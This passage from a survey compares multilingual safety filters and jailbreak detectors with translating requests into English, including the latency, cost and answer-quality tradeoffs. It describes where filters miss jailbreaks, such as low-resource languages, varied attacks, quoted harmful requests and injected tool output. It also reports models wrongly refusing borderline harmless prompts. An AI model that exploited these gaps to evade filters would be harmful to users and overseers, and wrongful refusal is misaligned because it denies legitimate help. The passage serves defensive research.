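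Neither is a low-resource language by the usual classifications, yet HaloGuard blocked most harmless prompts in both. Its developers attribute this to limited training data, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples, 28.7% and 30.1%. But their own breakdown of the training data shows smaller shares for the European group (26.7%) and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%), and HaloGuard did far better in both groups.

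The table has no row for the seven African languages, although they make up 8.4% of the training data. On PolyGuardPrompts, the developers compared HaloGuard only with other filters that read the original text. PolyGuard-Qwen scored an F1 of 87.1, between the scores of HaloGuard's two versions. Judging by the English row, a perfect translator could cut wrongful blocks in Hindi and Thai by about two thirds, but translation would probably increase them in the European languages.

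A larger filter may need less multilingual data. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained MrGuard, a filter with 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages, and had it write out its reasoning before each verdict. On the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, MrGuard averaged an F1 of 91.0 in its five training languages and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, three languages it was not trained on. The best of the other filters scored 61.4 in those three.

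### Comparing the meaning of requests

A provider can also skip training altogether and compare each request with a list of known attacks. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, the researchers collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and turned each one into a multilingual embedding, which should be nearly the same whatever language a prompt is in. For a new request *x*, the detector computes

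s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

where f(x) is the embedding of the request and c runs over the stored prompts. All the embeddings have length 1, so the product measures how closely two of them point in the same direction. The detector blocks the request if its best match exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested this in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, none of them low-resource. The table shows recall on four test sets when the threshold allows at most about 1% false positives. Google Translate produced the non-English versions.

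| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The detector works well on the first set, where most attacks follow familiar templates. The harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0 are much more varied, and the detector misses nearly all of them in every language, including English. The paper does not test a translation pipeline, but the English column shows how the detector would perform with perfect translation, which would add at most ten points on the first set and nothing on Aegis 2.0.

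The researchers also report that the detector cut successful jailbreaks on prompt-injection-safety by 96% on average across three models, but it probably also blocked many harmless prompts. In the test with Qwen3-4B and one set of Russian translations, it let through only 8 of 500 harmful prompts. At the 1% limit it would have let through almost 400, so the threshold must have been much looser.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, 2026) train a detector to compare meanings instead of relying on ready-made embeddings. They translate English prompts into other languages and back, and keep the translations that preserve the meaning. Training then places jailbreak prompts with similar intent close together, whatever their language, and farther from harmless ones. The dataset is small, with 1,239 jailbreak prompts and 2,232 harmless ones across 11 languages.

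Jiang and colleagues report an F1 of 98.5% overall and 97.1% on languages left out of training, much better than the codebook's results. But if the prompts come from the same sources, a new language is an easier test than a new kind of attack. The codebook also did well across languages until the attacks stopped resembling its stored examples.

### Filters that watch agents

The filters discussed so far judge a request on its own. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, often have a filter that reads the user's request and the agent's earlier steps to check each action before the agent takes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether such filters reach the same verdict when only the language of the request changes.

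They took 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents working on 58 user instructions about banking, travel and office tasks. They translated the instructions into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else in English, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the language of the instruction. They also made trivial spacing changes to the English instructions to measure random variation, and reworded the English instructions in six ways to separate the effect of language from that of wording.

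Translation changed the verdicts of most small and open filters more than rewording did. The table gives some of the 19 filters' scores on the English instructions and the change, in percentage points, when the instructions were in Amharic.

| Filter | Recall (English) | False positives (English) | Change in recall | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
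| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100.0% | 35.0% | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100.0% | 30.3% | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | +0.3 | +1.8 |

Only filters with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses of recall. Open filters with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall but tended to block more harmless steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this only a tendency because some small filters also blocked more harmless steps.

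The four filters built for agents changed their verdicts the most across languages, though not always for the worse. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, but it wrongly blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and a smaller share in every other language.

The frontier filters' false-positive rates and recall changed by about one point at most. But of these filters, only Gemini judged the Swahili and Amharic versions, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 judged only the German, French and Turkish ones.

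Gemini's stability is also weak evidence of how well it reads Amharic. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request from its input, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, because the agent's earlier steps already contained everything Gemini needed. A chat service's filter has no such record when someone sends a single harmful question.

For some requests, the verdicts changed far more than the average. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for an English request to recommend a hotel in Paris, and 92% when the same request was in Turkish. TS-Guard and several other filters changed their verdicts more often when the agent's own notes repeated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these filters react to a mismatch between the language of the notes and that of the request. Translating the request into English would remove the mismatch in this test,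 but the test does not cover agents that take notes in the user's language.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that translating before the check, or setting a separate threshold for each language, might help filters that block too much, but they tested no remedy. They also warn that nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, and that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the steps come from only 58 instructions.

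The harm in these test cases generally comes from instructions planted in web pages, files and other tool output, which stayed in English. The study therefore shows how an unfamiliar language disturbs a filter's judgement, but not how well the filter recognizes a harmful request written in that language.

### Which filters stand to gain from translation

Translation helps a filter when the gap between its English and original-language scores is larger than the drop in score caused by translation errors. That gap can be very large for filters trained only on English, as it was for WildGuard in Arabic, so even a mediocre translator should help them.

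The same comparison favours translation for some multilingual filters. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, HaloGuard's smaller version would be right about 63% of the time in Hindi and 89% in English, a gap of 26 points. X-Guard's translator lowered its English safety model's score by 12 points in Hindi. If the loss were the same here, translation would raise HaloGuard's accuracy in Hindi by about 14 points. In Thai the gain would be about 8 points. However, X-Guard's loss was measured on answers, and translation may reduce accuracy more on short requests.

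CREST's gap in Javanese is only about three points of F1 on each of the two mixed test sets, while X-Guard's translator lowered accuracy in Javanese by about 25 points. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a provider would need a far better translator for translating Javanese to make sense with CREST. CREST's gap might well be larger for prompts that Javanese speakers wrote themselves.

Translation would help other filters little because language is not their main problem. The codebook detector also misses varied attacks in English. With translation, Nemotron Nano 9B would recover at most 7.4 points of recall in Amharic and still miss 46% of unsafe steps, so replacing it would help far more than translating its input. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no lost recall to recover on the agent test.

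A provider could choose by language, translating Hindi and Thai for HaloGuard and letting the filter read French and Spanish directly. There is little evidence to guide the choice for Zulu. HaloGuard was trained on Zulu, but its results by language group don't include it, and neither do CREST's published language clusters.

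## How much delay and money does translation add?

Nearly all requests to a chat service are harmless, so translation mostly delays ordinary users, and most of its cost comes from their messages. The delay and cost depend mainly on whether the pipeline translates only the request or the answer too.

### The wait for the first words

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing the words as the model writes them. Someone who can start reading after half a second hardly notices how long the rest takes, so the wait for the first words matters most.

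Check-only translation may not lengthen this wait at all, because the main model can start on the original request while the translator and the filter work. The service holds the answer back until the filter gives its verdict, so the user waits for the slower of the two:

Wait (check-only) = detection + max(request translation + filter, model's time to first word)

If the filter blocks the request, the service discards whatever the model has written but still pays for it. A model that uses tools could fetch a web page or send an email before the filter finishes, so the service has to hold back tool calls as well as text until then.

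In the full English pipeline, the model can't start until it has an English request, and the user sees nothing until the answer has gone through the translator:

Wait (full pipeline) = detection + request translation + max(filter, model's time to first word) + writing the answer + answer translation

The provider can translate the answer one sentence at a time as the model writes it. Translating word by word wouldn't work because languages order words differently. Amharic, for example, puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so the translator needs most of an English sentence before it can write the Amharic one. With sentence-by-sentence translation, the last two terms of the formula cover only the first sentence, and the translator works on each later sentence while the model writes the next. But the translator has less context, so it may get a pronoun or a technical term wrong.

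Checking the answer also interferes with streaming in check-only translation, because the service would have to translate each sentence into English and run the filter on it before showing the original to the user.

The filter itself is fast. *BabelSafe* (2026), which introduces a multilingual safety benchmark, reports average times per text on a single Nvidia A100 graphics card. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 took 0.053 seconds, and the 8-billion-parameter version took 0.111 seconds. DuoGuard, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.021 seconds. A filter that writes an assessment before its label, as X-Guard does, would take longer.

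### Token counts by language

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge per token. The tokenizer, which splits the text, usually learns its pieces from mostly English data, so the same content takes more tokens in most other languages. An answer in Amharic therefore costs more and takes longer to generate than the same answer in English.

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) used 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used 120 Python tutoring items. The table gives the ratios of their token counts to English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which the GPT-5 models also use. The last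 column is from *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), which measured tokens per word instead.

| Language | Universal Declaration | FLORES sentences | Python tutoring | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.42 | – | – | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 1.59 | – | – |
| Zulu | 1.62 | – | – | 2.26 |
| Bengali | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.56 | – |
| Tamil | 2.31 | 2.00 | – | – |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | – | 2.37 | 1.85 |
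| Amharic | 6.76 | 5.91 | – | 7.36 |

The first three columns agree fairly well. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but his counts use public texts and tokenizers and closely match the others in Hindi and Bengali. Yoruba's ratio may be lower on the tutoring items because they contain code and English terms that stay the same in every language.

Somide treats the per-word ratio as the extra cost of the same content, which is wrong for languages that use more or fewer words than English. The ratio overstates the cost for Zulu, which uses one word where English needs several, and understates it for Yoruba, which uses more words than English.

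These ratios have fallen a lot for some languages. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 times as many on GPT-4o's. The ratios also differ between models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that Tigrinya, which uses the same script as Amharic, took 3.4 times as many tokens per character as English on Gemini, 8.4 times as many on the GPT-5 line and 10.8 times as many on Mistral. The Tigrinya figures probably overstate the gap for equal content, since each character in its script stands for a whole syllable.

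A language's ratio can fall because English has become more expensive. Tigrinya's ratio fell from 6.2 on Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 4.5 on Claude 4.7 and 4.8 because the newer tokenizer uses about a third more tokens for English and about as many as before for Tigrinya. Working in English therefore saves less on the newer models.

### A worked example of the delay

Suppose the main model takes half a second to start and then writes 100 tokens per second. A typical answer is 500 tokens in English, with 25 in the first sentence. The translator takes 0.3 seconds for the request or for one sentence of the answer, and 1 second for the whole answer. The filter is the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and language detection takes no noticeable time. Only the filter's time was measured. Translator speed depends on the model, hardware and load, so a provider should use its own figures.

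The table gives the seconds until the first words and until the complete answer, with Câmara's ratios for Zulu and Amharic.

| Design | First words | Complete, Zulu | Complete, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.5 | 8.6 | 34.3 |
| Check-only, beside generation | 0.5 | 8.6 | 34.3 |
| Check-only, before generation | 0.9 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| Full pipeline, whole answer at once | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
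| Full pipeline, sentence by sentence | 1.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Self-translation in separate calls | 7.3 | 15.4 | 41.1 |

Check-only translation adds no delay in this example, because the check finishes before the model produces its first word. If a language model took two seconds to translate the request, the user would wait about 2.1 seconds instead of 0.5. With the full pipeline, the user waits almost 7 seconds for the first words, and translating sentence by sentence cuts this to about 1.4 seconds.

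The full pipeline also completes the answer sooner than the undefended model, especially in Amharic, because the model writes far fewer tokens in English. This result, like Somide's time multipliers, is calculated on the assumption that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens. The advantage disappears in self-translation because the model has to write the answer in English and then again in Amharic.

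Most chat users wouldn't benefit from the faster finish, because even an Amharic answer that takes 34 seconds to write appears faster than most people would read it. The faster finish would matter for services that can't stream, such as text-message advice for farmers, one of Somide's examples.

### What translation costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $20 per million characters for its standard model, after 500,000 free characters a month. Yong and colleagues quoted the same price in 2023. At that price, translating a 300-character request and a 2,000-character answer costs 4.6 cents. Generating the English answer, which is about 500 tokens long, costs 0.5 cents at the $10 per million output tokens that Somide lists for GPT-5 in June 2026. Translation therefore costs about nine times as much as the answer.

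Google's translation language model costs about the same, at $10 per million characters in each direction. A custom-trained model starts at $80 per million, which would bring the total to 18.4 cents. *Best AI Translation Engines in 2026* (2026), a page by the translation company Globalization Partners, lists Microsoft's Azure at $10 per million characters and Amazon at $15, so the exchange costs 2.3 and 3.5 cents.

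A general language model can be far cheaper. Somide lists Google's open Gemma 4 model at $0.39 per million input tokens and $0.97 per million output tokens. Even in Amharic, both translations together would cost about 0.2 cents. A model that reasons before translating would cost more, and Gemma may translate some languages worse than a dedicated service.

The next table gives the total cost per exchange in cents. The costs are based on GPT-5's prices for the main model ($2.50 per million tokens in and $10 out), Câmara's token ratios, and the assumption that texts have the same number of characters in every language. They exclude the filter and the provider's standing instructions.

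| Design | Zulu | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Check-only, Google | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Check-only with answer check, Google | 5.4 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Full pipeline, Google | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Full pipeline, Azure | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Full pipeline, Gemma 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Self-translation in separate calls | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

With check-only translation, the translation fee is 0.6 cents at Google's price. If the provider also checks the answer, it pays the same translation fee as in the full pipeline, plus the cost of the extra tokens needed to answer in the original language.

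The full pipeline can cost less than having no defense at all. Translation pays for itself when a language's token ratio is above this threshold:

Break-even ratio = 1 + translation cost / cost of the English exchange

The threshold is about 9.9 with Google, 5.4 with Azure and 1.4 with Gemma 4. Amharic exceeds the Azure threshold, and even Zulu exceeds the Gemma threshold. A more expensive main model lowers the threshold because each token saved is worth more. If GPT-5 cost five times as much, the threshold with Google would be about 2.8, and translating would save money in Yoruba.

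The full pipeline compares even better on cost in long conversations, because a chat service normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. The pipeline can keep that history in English and translate only the new text. Ten exchanges of the same size would cost about 58 cents with Google's translator. Without translation, they would cost about 79 cents in Amharic but only 19 cents in Zulu. Many providers charge less for text they have already processed, which would reduce the savings.

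A provider with many Amharic speakers could also switch to a main model whose tokenizer suits the language. Somide estimates that a bank's chat assistant handling a million Amharic queries a month would cost about $1.35 million a year on GPT-5, $49,500 on Gemma 4, and $250,000 on GPT-5 in English with Gemma as translator. All the Amharic amounts are probably somewhat high because he counts tokens per word, but that would not change the order of the three options. The cheapest option might well give worse answers or refuse fewer harmful requests.

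### Running a translator in-house

A provider that runs its own translator pays for the hardware whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a suitable graphics card rents for $2 an hour, or $1,440 for a 30-day month. The provider would need about 31,000 exchanges a month to match Google's price of 4.6 cents per exchange. Matching Gemma's 0.2 cents would take about 720,000, if one card could handle that many. A small service would therefore save little by running the translator itself, though it might still do so to keep messages private.

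Short messages also cost more than their length suggests when the translator is a language model. Burkert and colleagues found that some models add input tokens to every request, in some cases as many as the sentence itself contains. Translating an answer one sentence at a time adds the cost of these tokens, and of repeating the instructions, to every sentence. Google charges by the character, so splitting the answer into sentences costs nothing extra there.

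### Translating only some languages

Most services could avoid most of these costs by translating only the languages where translation helps. If a share *s* of exchanges goes through translation, the average cost of translation is

Average translation cost = s × translation cost per exchange

Suppose half of a service's traffic is in English, 45% in other well-resourced languages and 5% in low-resource ones. Translating all non-English traffic with Google's translator and the full pipeline would cost an average of 2.3 cents per exchange. Translating only the low-resource languages would cost 0.23 cents, and speakers of the other languages would wait only for language detection.

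Language detection could cost more than translation. Google doesn't charge extra to detect the language of text it translates, but it charges the same $20 per million characters for detection alone. Sending Google every 300-character request for detection would add 0.6 cents per exchange, more than twice the cost of translating the low-resource ones. A provider should therefore run its own small detector.

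Sending only flagged requests through the full English pipeline would also save money. At X-Guard's error rates outside English, about 23% of requests in low-resource languages would be flagged. Translation would then cost an average of about 1.5 cents per request across all these requests, compared with 4.6 cents if every answer were translated. The 77% that weren't flagged would get the model's original answer with little or no extra delay.

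### Sending messages to another company

A hosted translator receives every request in check-only translation without an answer check, and both sides of the conversation in the full pipeline. Users may have written about their health, debts or relatives, and few would expect their text to go to a second company.

Câmara suggests that anyone buying a language model service check where requests end up, how long the company keeps them and whether it trains future models on them. The same questions apply to a translation service. DeepL's *Choosing a translation API?* says companies should treat free translation tools as a compliance risk. The warning is reasonable even though DeepL sells a paid alternative, because a business needs contract terms covering what happens to its users' text.

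Translating only some languages reduces the number of messages that leave the service, but it makes privacy unequal, since Zulu speakers' messages would go to another company while English speakers' would not. If the provider already rents its main model from the company that runs the translator, no new company sees the text, though the two services may have different terms. Running the translator on the provider's own hardware avoids sending messages to another company and can help where customers require their data to stay in the country.

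## Do models answer better or worse from an English translation of the question?

Translation can change the main model's answer only in designs where the model works from the English text, such as the full English pipeline.

The change can help or hurt harmless users. Most models have read far more English than any other language and tend to reason better in it. But a translation can drop or change something that the answer depends on. On a test with right and wrong answers, the effect on accuracy is

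Change in accuracy = (English − original) − (English − translated)

Here "English" is the model's accuracy on a flawless English version of the questions, "original" is its accuracy in the user's language, and "translated" is its accuracy on machine translations. The English score cancels out, but keeping it shows where a gain or loss comes from. The first bracket is the most accuracy that translation could add, and the second is the accuracy lost through machine translation.

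### Maths problems in 2022

Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) measured all three numbers in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. Professional translators put 250 English grade-school maths problems into ten languages without using machine translation, which produced MGSM, a test set still in use. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were given a few solved examples and then worked through each problem step by step, either in the language the translators had put it into or in English from Google's translation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

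| Language | GPT-3, original | GPT-3, translated | PaLM, original | PaLM, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36.0 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 41.2 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Telugu | 0.4 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 49.6 |
| Bengali | 6.4 | 41.2 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| Swahili | 11.2 | 37.6 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| English problems | 53.6 | – | 62.4 | – |

GPT-3 scored 42.4 points higher in English than in Swahili. Translation errors lost 16.0 of those points, so translating the Swahili questions into English raised its score by 26.4. PaLM was much better at Swahili, so it had less to gain, and translation raised its score by 16 points. In Thai, PaLM scored only 9.6 points below its English score, and translation errors lost 11.6. The net loss of two points is only five problems and could be chance, but translation clearly didn't help PaLM in Thai.

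### When the model translates for itself

A separate translator has learned from large collections of paired sentences that the main model may never have seen. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune et al., 2023) tested whether translation still helps without that extra training. Each model translated the question into English in one step and answered the English text in another, which matches self-translation in two calls. The paper compared this with answering the original question directly and with using translations by NLLB, a separate translator.

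The largest model, LLaMA 30B, averaged 43.1% over five tasks when it answered from the original questions, 46.6% from its own translations and 54.2% from NLLB's. Results differed greatly between languages. The next table gives its accuracy on XCOPA, a common-sense test in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Language | Direct | Self-translation | NLLB translation |
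|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 71.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Chinese | 62.2 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Haitian Creole | 51.8 | 53.0 | 71.2 |
| Swahili | 52.4 | 50.2 | 70.6 |
| Quechua | 49.4 | 49.4 | 52.6 |

Self-translation achieved most of the possible gain in Italian and Chinese but none in Swahili, where LLaMA's accuracy was near chance with or without it. A defense aimed at low-resource languages therefore gets the least benefit where it needs it most. NLLB also did poorly on Quechua, with by far the lowest translation quality scores in the researchers' test.

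XGLM, a model trained on many languages, could translate some Swahili. Its accuracy on the Swahili portion of XCOPA rose from 60.0% to 62.8% when it translated the questions into English itself, and to 66.8% when NLLB, a dedicated translator, did so. Etxaniz and colleagues expected the gap between self-translation and dedicated translators to close as models got stronger. In their data, the gap narrowed from 3.3 points to 1.7 as XGLM's size increased, but stayed at about seven points for LLaMA.

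They also warn that all of these test sets are human translations, which can distort tests that involve machine translation. As with machine-translated jailbreak prompts, the results may be better than they would be for questions originally written in Swahili.

### Two conflicting results from 2024

*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of prompting ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama-2-70B-Chat on six benchmarks in 24 languages. Both models had their best overall average when the questions were translated with Google and answered in English. In lower-resource languages, ChatGPT averaged 41.8 when it reasoned in the original language and 59.0 with Google's translations, compared with 53.8 and 61.4 in high-resource languages. The lower-resource group is the tested languages that each make up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so it includes Korean and Arabic.

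The translator mattered a lot. On maths in the lower tier, ChatGPT scored 27.1% in the original languages, 54.1% with NLLB translations and 72.7% with Google translations. News summarization was an exception, as ChatGPT scored slightly higher when it worked in the original language with a simple prompt (29.9 against 28.9 in the lower tier).

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on real user requests to ChatGPT, up to 100 in each of ten languages, and had GPT-4o score the answers. Llama-2 did better with translation in every language. ChatGPT did better with the original request in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while in lower-resource languages it did better with translation in some and with the original in others. According to GPT-4o, 30% to 74% of the requests, depending on the language, needed local cultural knowledge.

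The researchers also translated the answers back into the original language, so this is close to what harmless users of the full English pipeline would experience. The results combine the effect of an English question with the damage from the second translation. Llama-2 improved despite that damage.

*Breaking the Language Barrier* (Intrator, Halfon and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. The larger version of Google's PaLM 2 did better with the original text than with a translation in 94 of 108 languages. *Pre-translation vs. direct inference in multilingual LLM applications* (Goldenberg and Aizenberg, 2024), by two of the same researchers, lists seven languages in which translation consistently gave better results: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. It classes all seven as low-resource, but about 85% of low-resource languages did better without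 translation.

The tests included reading comprehension, where the correct answer is often a phrase copied from the passage. A model that sees only a translated passage can't copy the phrase exactly. To allow for this, the researchers also translated the correct answers and the direct answers into English and scored them in English. Direct answering still scored higher.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the models. Google trained PaLM 2 on far more multilingual text than its predecessors, and the PaLM 2 study tested only Google models. Two other papers fit this explanation. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), translation helped most models match claims to existing fact-checks but hurt Command R+, which was trained on more languages. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) concludes that answering directly works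 better in languages a model handles well, but translation is still better for low-resource ones.

### How much of the benefit remains

The best models have almost nothing to gain from translation on simple maths. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a corrected version of MGSM and a better way of extracting the models' answers. With both, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 98.8% and 100% of the problems in every language. It scored 99.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English, a difference of one problem. Small models have more to gain. GPT OSS 20B, an open model, solved 79.6% in Swahili and 99.6% in English in one run on the corrected problems.

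*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, using DeepSeek-v3.1 on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions translated from English. In one condition, both the instructions and the question were in the language being tested. In the other, a single English prompt told the model to translate the question and then answer it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

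| Language | Original | Self-translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 86.4 | 86.8 | +0.4 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | +1.3 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | +3.1 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | +7.5 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | +22.6 |
| Korean | 36.1 | 84.8 | +48.7 |

The benefit of translating into English has nearly vanished in the better-resourced languages, apart from Korean, but remains large in Swahili, Sinhala and Yoruba. Even after translation, Yoruba trails Spanish by 25 points, which suggests that the model translates Yoruba badly. A dedicated translator might close some of that gap.

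Korean accounts for about half of the average gain over all ten languages. Its low score is more likely due to a badly translated instruction or a scoring error than to a severe lack of Korean training data, which is Wu and colleagues' explanation. Korean has a lot of text on the web, and in another of their runs, accuracy in Korean rose to 86.6% when only the instructions were in English and the question stayed in Korean.

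For the other languages, the same comparison separates the benefit of English instructions and reasoning from the benefit of translating the question. The next table shows it alongside the older studies.

| Test | Everything in the original language | English instructions or reasoning, original question | Question translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, maths, Swahili (2022) | 11.2 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
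| ChatGPT, six benchmarks, lower-resource languages (2024) | 41.8 | 49.6 | 59.0 |
| Global-MMLU, Swahili (2026) | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Global-MMLU, Sinhala (2026) | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Global-MMLU, Yoruba (2026) | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

In the older tests, models achieved less than half of the gain when the question was left untranslated. In the 2026 test, they achieved about three quarters of it in Swahili and Sinhala and all of it in Yoruba. Wu and colleagues label the 2026 runs as Llama-3.3-70B, but the averages don't match their other Llama results, so the model may be DeepSeek. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a provider using check-only translation can get most of the accuracy benefit by writing its instructions in English and leaving the user's question untranslated.

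No comparison of this kind seems to cover the strongest models of 2026. Those models probably need translation less than DeepSeek-v3.1 did, at least on easy tasks. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that even Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. But *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) reports that gaps persist on complex reasoning, especially in low-resource languages.

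### Translating only the questions that need it

Translation improves answers to some questions and worsens answers to others, so several researchers have tried to decide for each question whether to translate it. If Wu and colleagues could always have picked the better of DeepSeek's answers to the original and translated questions, accuracy on Global-MMLU would have been 88.3%, compared with 81.7% from always translating. Their trained classifier reached only 82.3%, and it needed both answers before it could choose. Asking the model itself whether to translate gave lower accuracy than always translating.

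Other systems look for signs that the model has misunderstood the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes a detector that adds an English translation only when it predicts a misunderstanding. This helped most in low-resource languages. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, the model learns to call an external translator when its own reasoning is unreliable.

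These methods would make poor defenses. They skip the translation when the model understands the Zulu, which is exactly when a jailbreak can work.

### Questions that don't survive translation

Maths problems and exam questions are among the easiest things to translate. A clumsy translation of a maths problem still has the same numbers in it, and the answer options in an exam question help the model guess what a garbled question meant. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models generally reason better in English, but that a substantial share of their wrong answers in English still come from translation mistakes they would have avoided in the original language.

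The answer to some questions depends on the original words. A student might ask in Swahili, "Correct the grammar of this sentence: Watoto anacheza nje." The sentence is meant to say that the children are playing outside, but its verb has the singular prefix *a-* instead of the plural *wa-*. The correct version is "Watoto wanacheza nje."

A good translator will produce "Correct the grammar of this sentence: The children are playing outside." This removes the mistake, so the model will reply that the sentence is already correct. A more literal translator might write "The children is playing outside." The model would change "is" to "are", which wouldn't help the student with Swahili prefixes. A better model or translator wouldn't help, because the error exists only in the Swahili.

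Check-only translation doesn't have this problem. Self-translation in one call may also avoid it, since the student's sentence is still in the prompt.

*MultiNRC* (2025), a reasoning test written by native speakers, shows which other questions fall into this group. Its annotators wrote English versions of the questions about maths and about culture and tradition, but could not reliably do so for riddles, wordplay and questions about how a language works, even when starting from machine translations by five leading models. The same difficulty should affect requests to check spelling, find a rhyme or make a letter sound more polite.

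Questions about local facts can survive translation, but they often lose information. For example, Mto wa Mbu is a town in Tanzania whose name means "river of mosquitoes", so translating the name literally turns a question about hotels there into nonsense. Models may also recall local facts better in the local language. On *CulturALL* (2026), a test of everyday tasks set in particular cultures, English translations scored 36.40%, which the paper gives as 8.08% lower than the original prompts. The paper's hypothesis is that translation dilutes the cultural context.

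Mistranslation may not be the main cause of such losses. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), native speakers rated English translations of multiple-choice questions, many of them about local culture. In most languages, almost none of the translations lost important meaning.

The tests that favour translation contain few culturally sensitive questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) counts 27.8% of Global-MMLU's questions as culturally sensitive, compared with 97.8% in a Swedish test written from scratch. Global-MMLU's sensitive questions were also originally in English, which may be why translation helped with them as much as with the rest. In Wu and colleagues' Swahili results, translation added 6.2 points on the sensitive questions and 5.2 on the others. *MSQA* (2026) builds all 1,064 of its questions from local sources in 11 language groups, so that a model can't succeed just by translating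 facts it learned in English.

A provider could translate only the instruction and leave quoted text as it is. The student's sentence would then reach the model unchanged. *Beyond English* (2025) reports that translating selected parts of a prompt consistently beat translating all of it or none of it. But an attacker could put a harmful request in quotation marks and ask the model to follow it. The filter could check a translation of the whole message, but the main model would still read the quoted request in Zulu, as in check-only translation.

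### Refusals of harmless questions

No published study seems to measure whether models refuse harmless questions more often after translation into English. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere tested its Command A model on English prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, translated into other languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compares wrongful refusals across languages but doesn't translate the questions into English.

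Refusal rates for harmless prompts in their original languages vary widely by model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Llama refused 25.0% of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones in Amharic and 20.8% in Bengali, while Olmo refused 6.5% and 44.3%. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the prompts are deliberately borderline. Further safety training with multilingual templates cut Llama's rates to 0.0% and 1.1%, respectively.

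A faithful translation should move the refusal rate towards the model's rate in English. That would help users if the model wrongly refuses more often in their language than in English, and hurt them if the model is more cautious in English.

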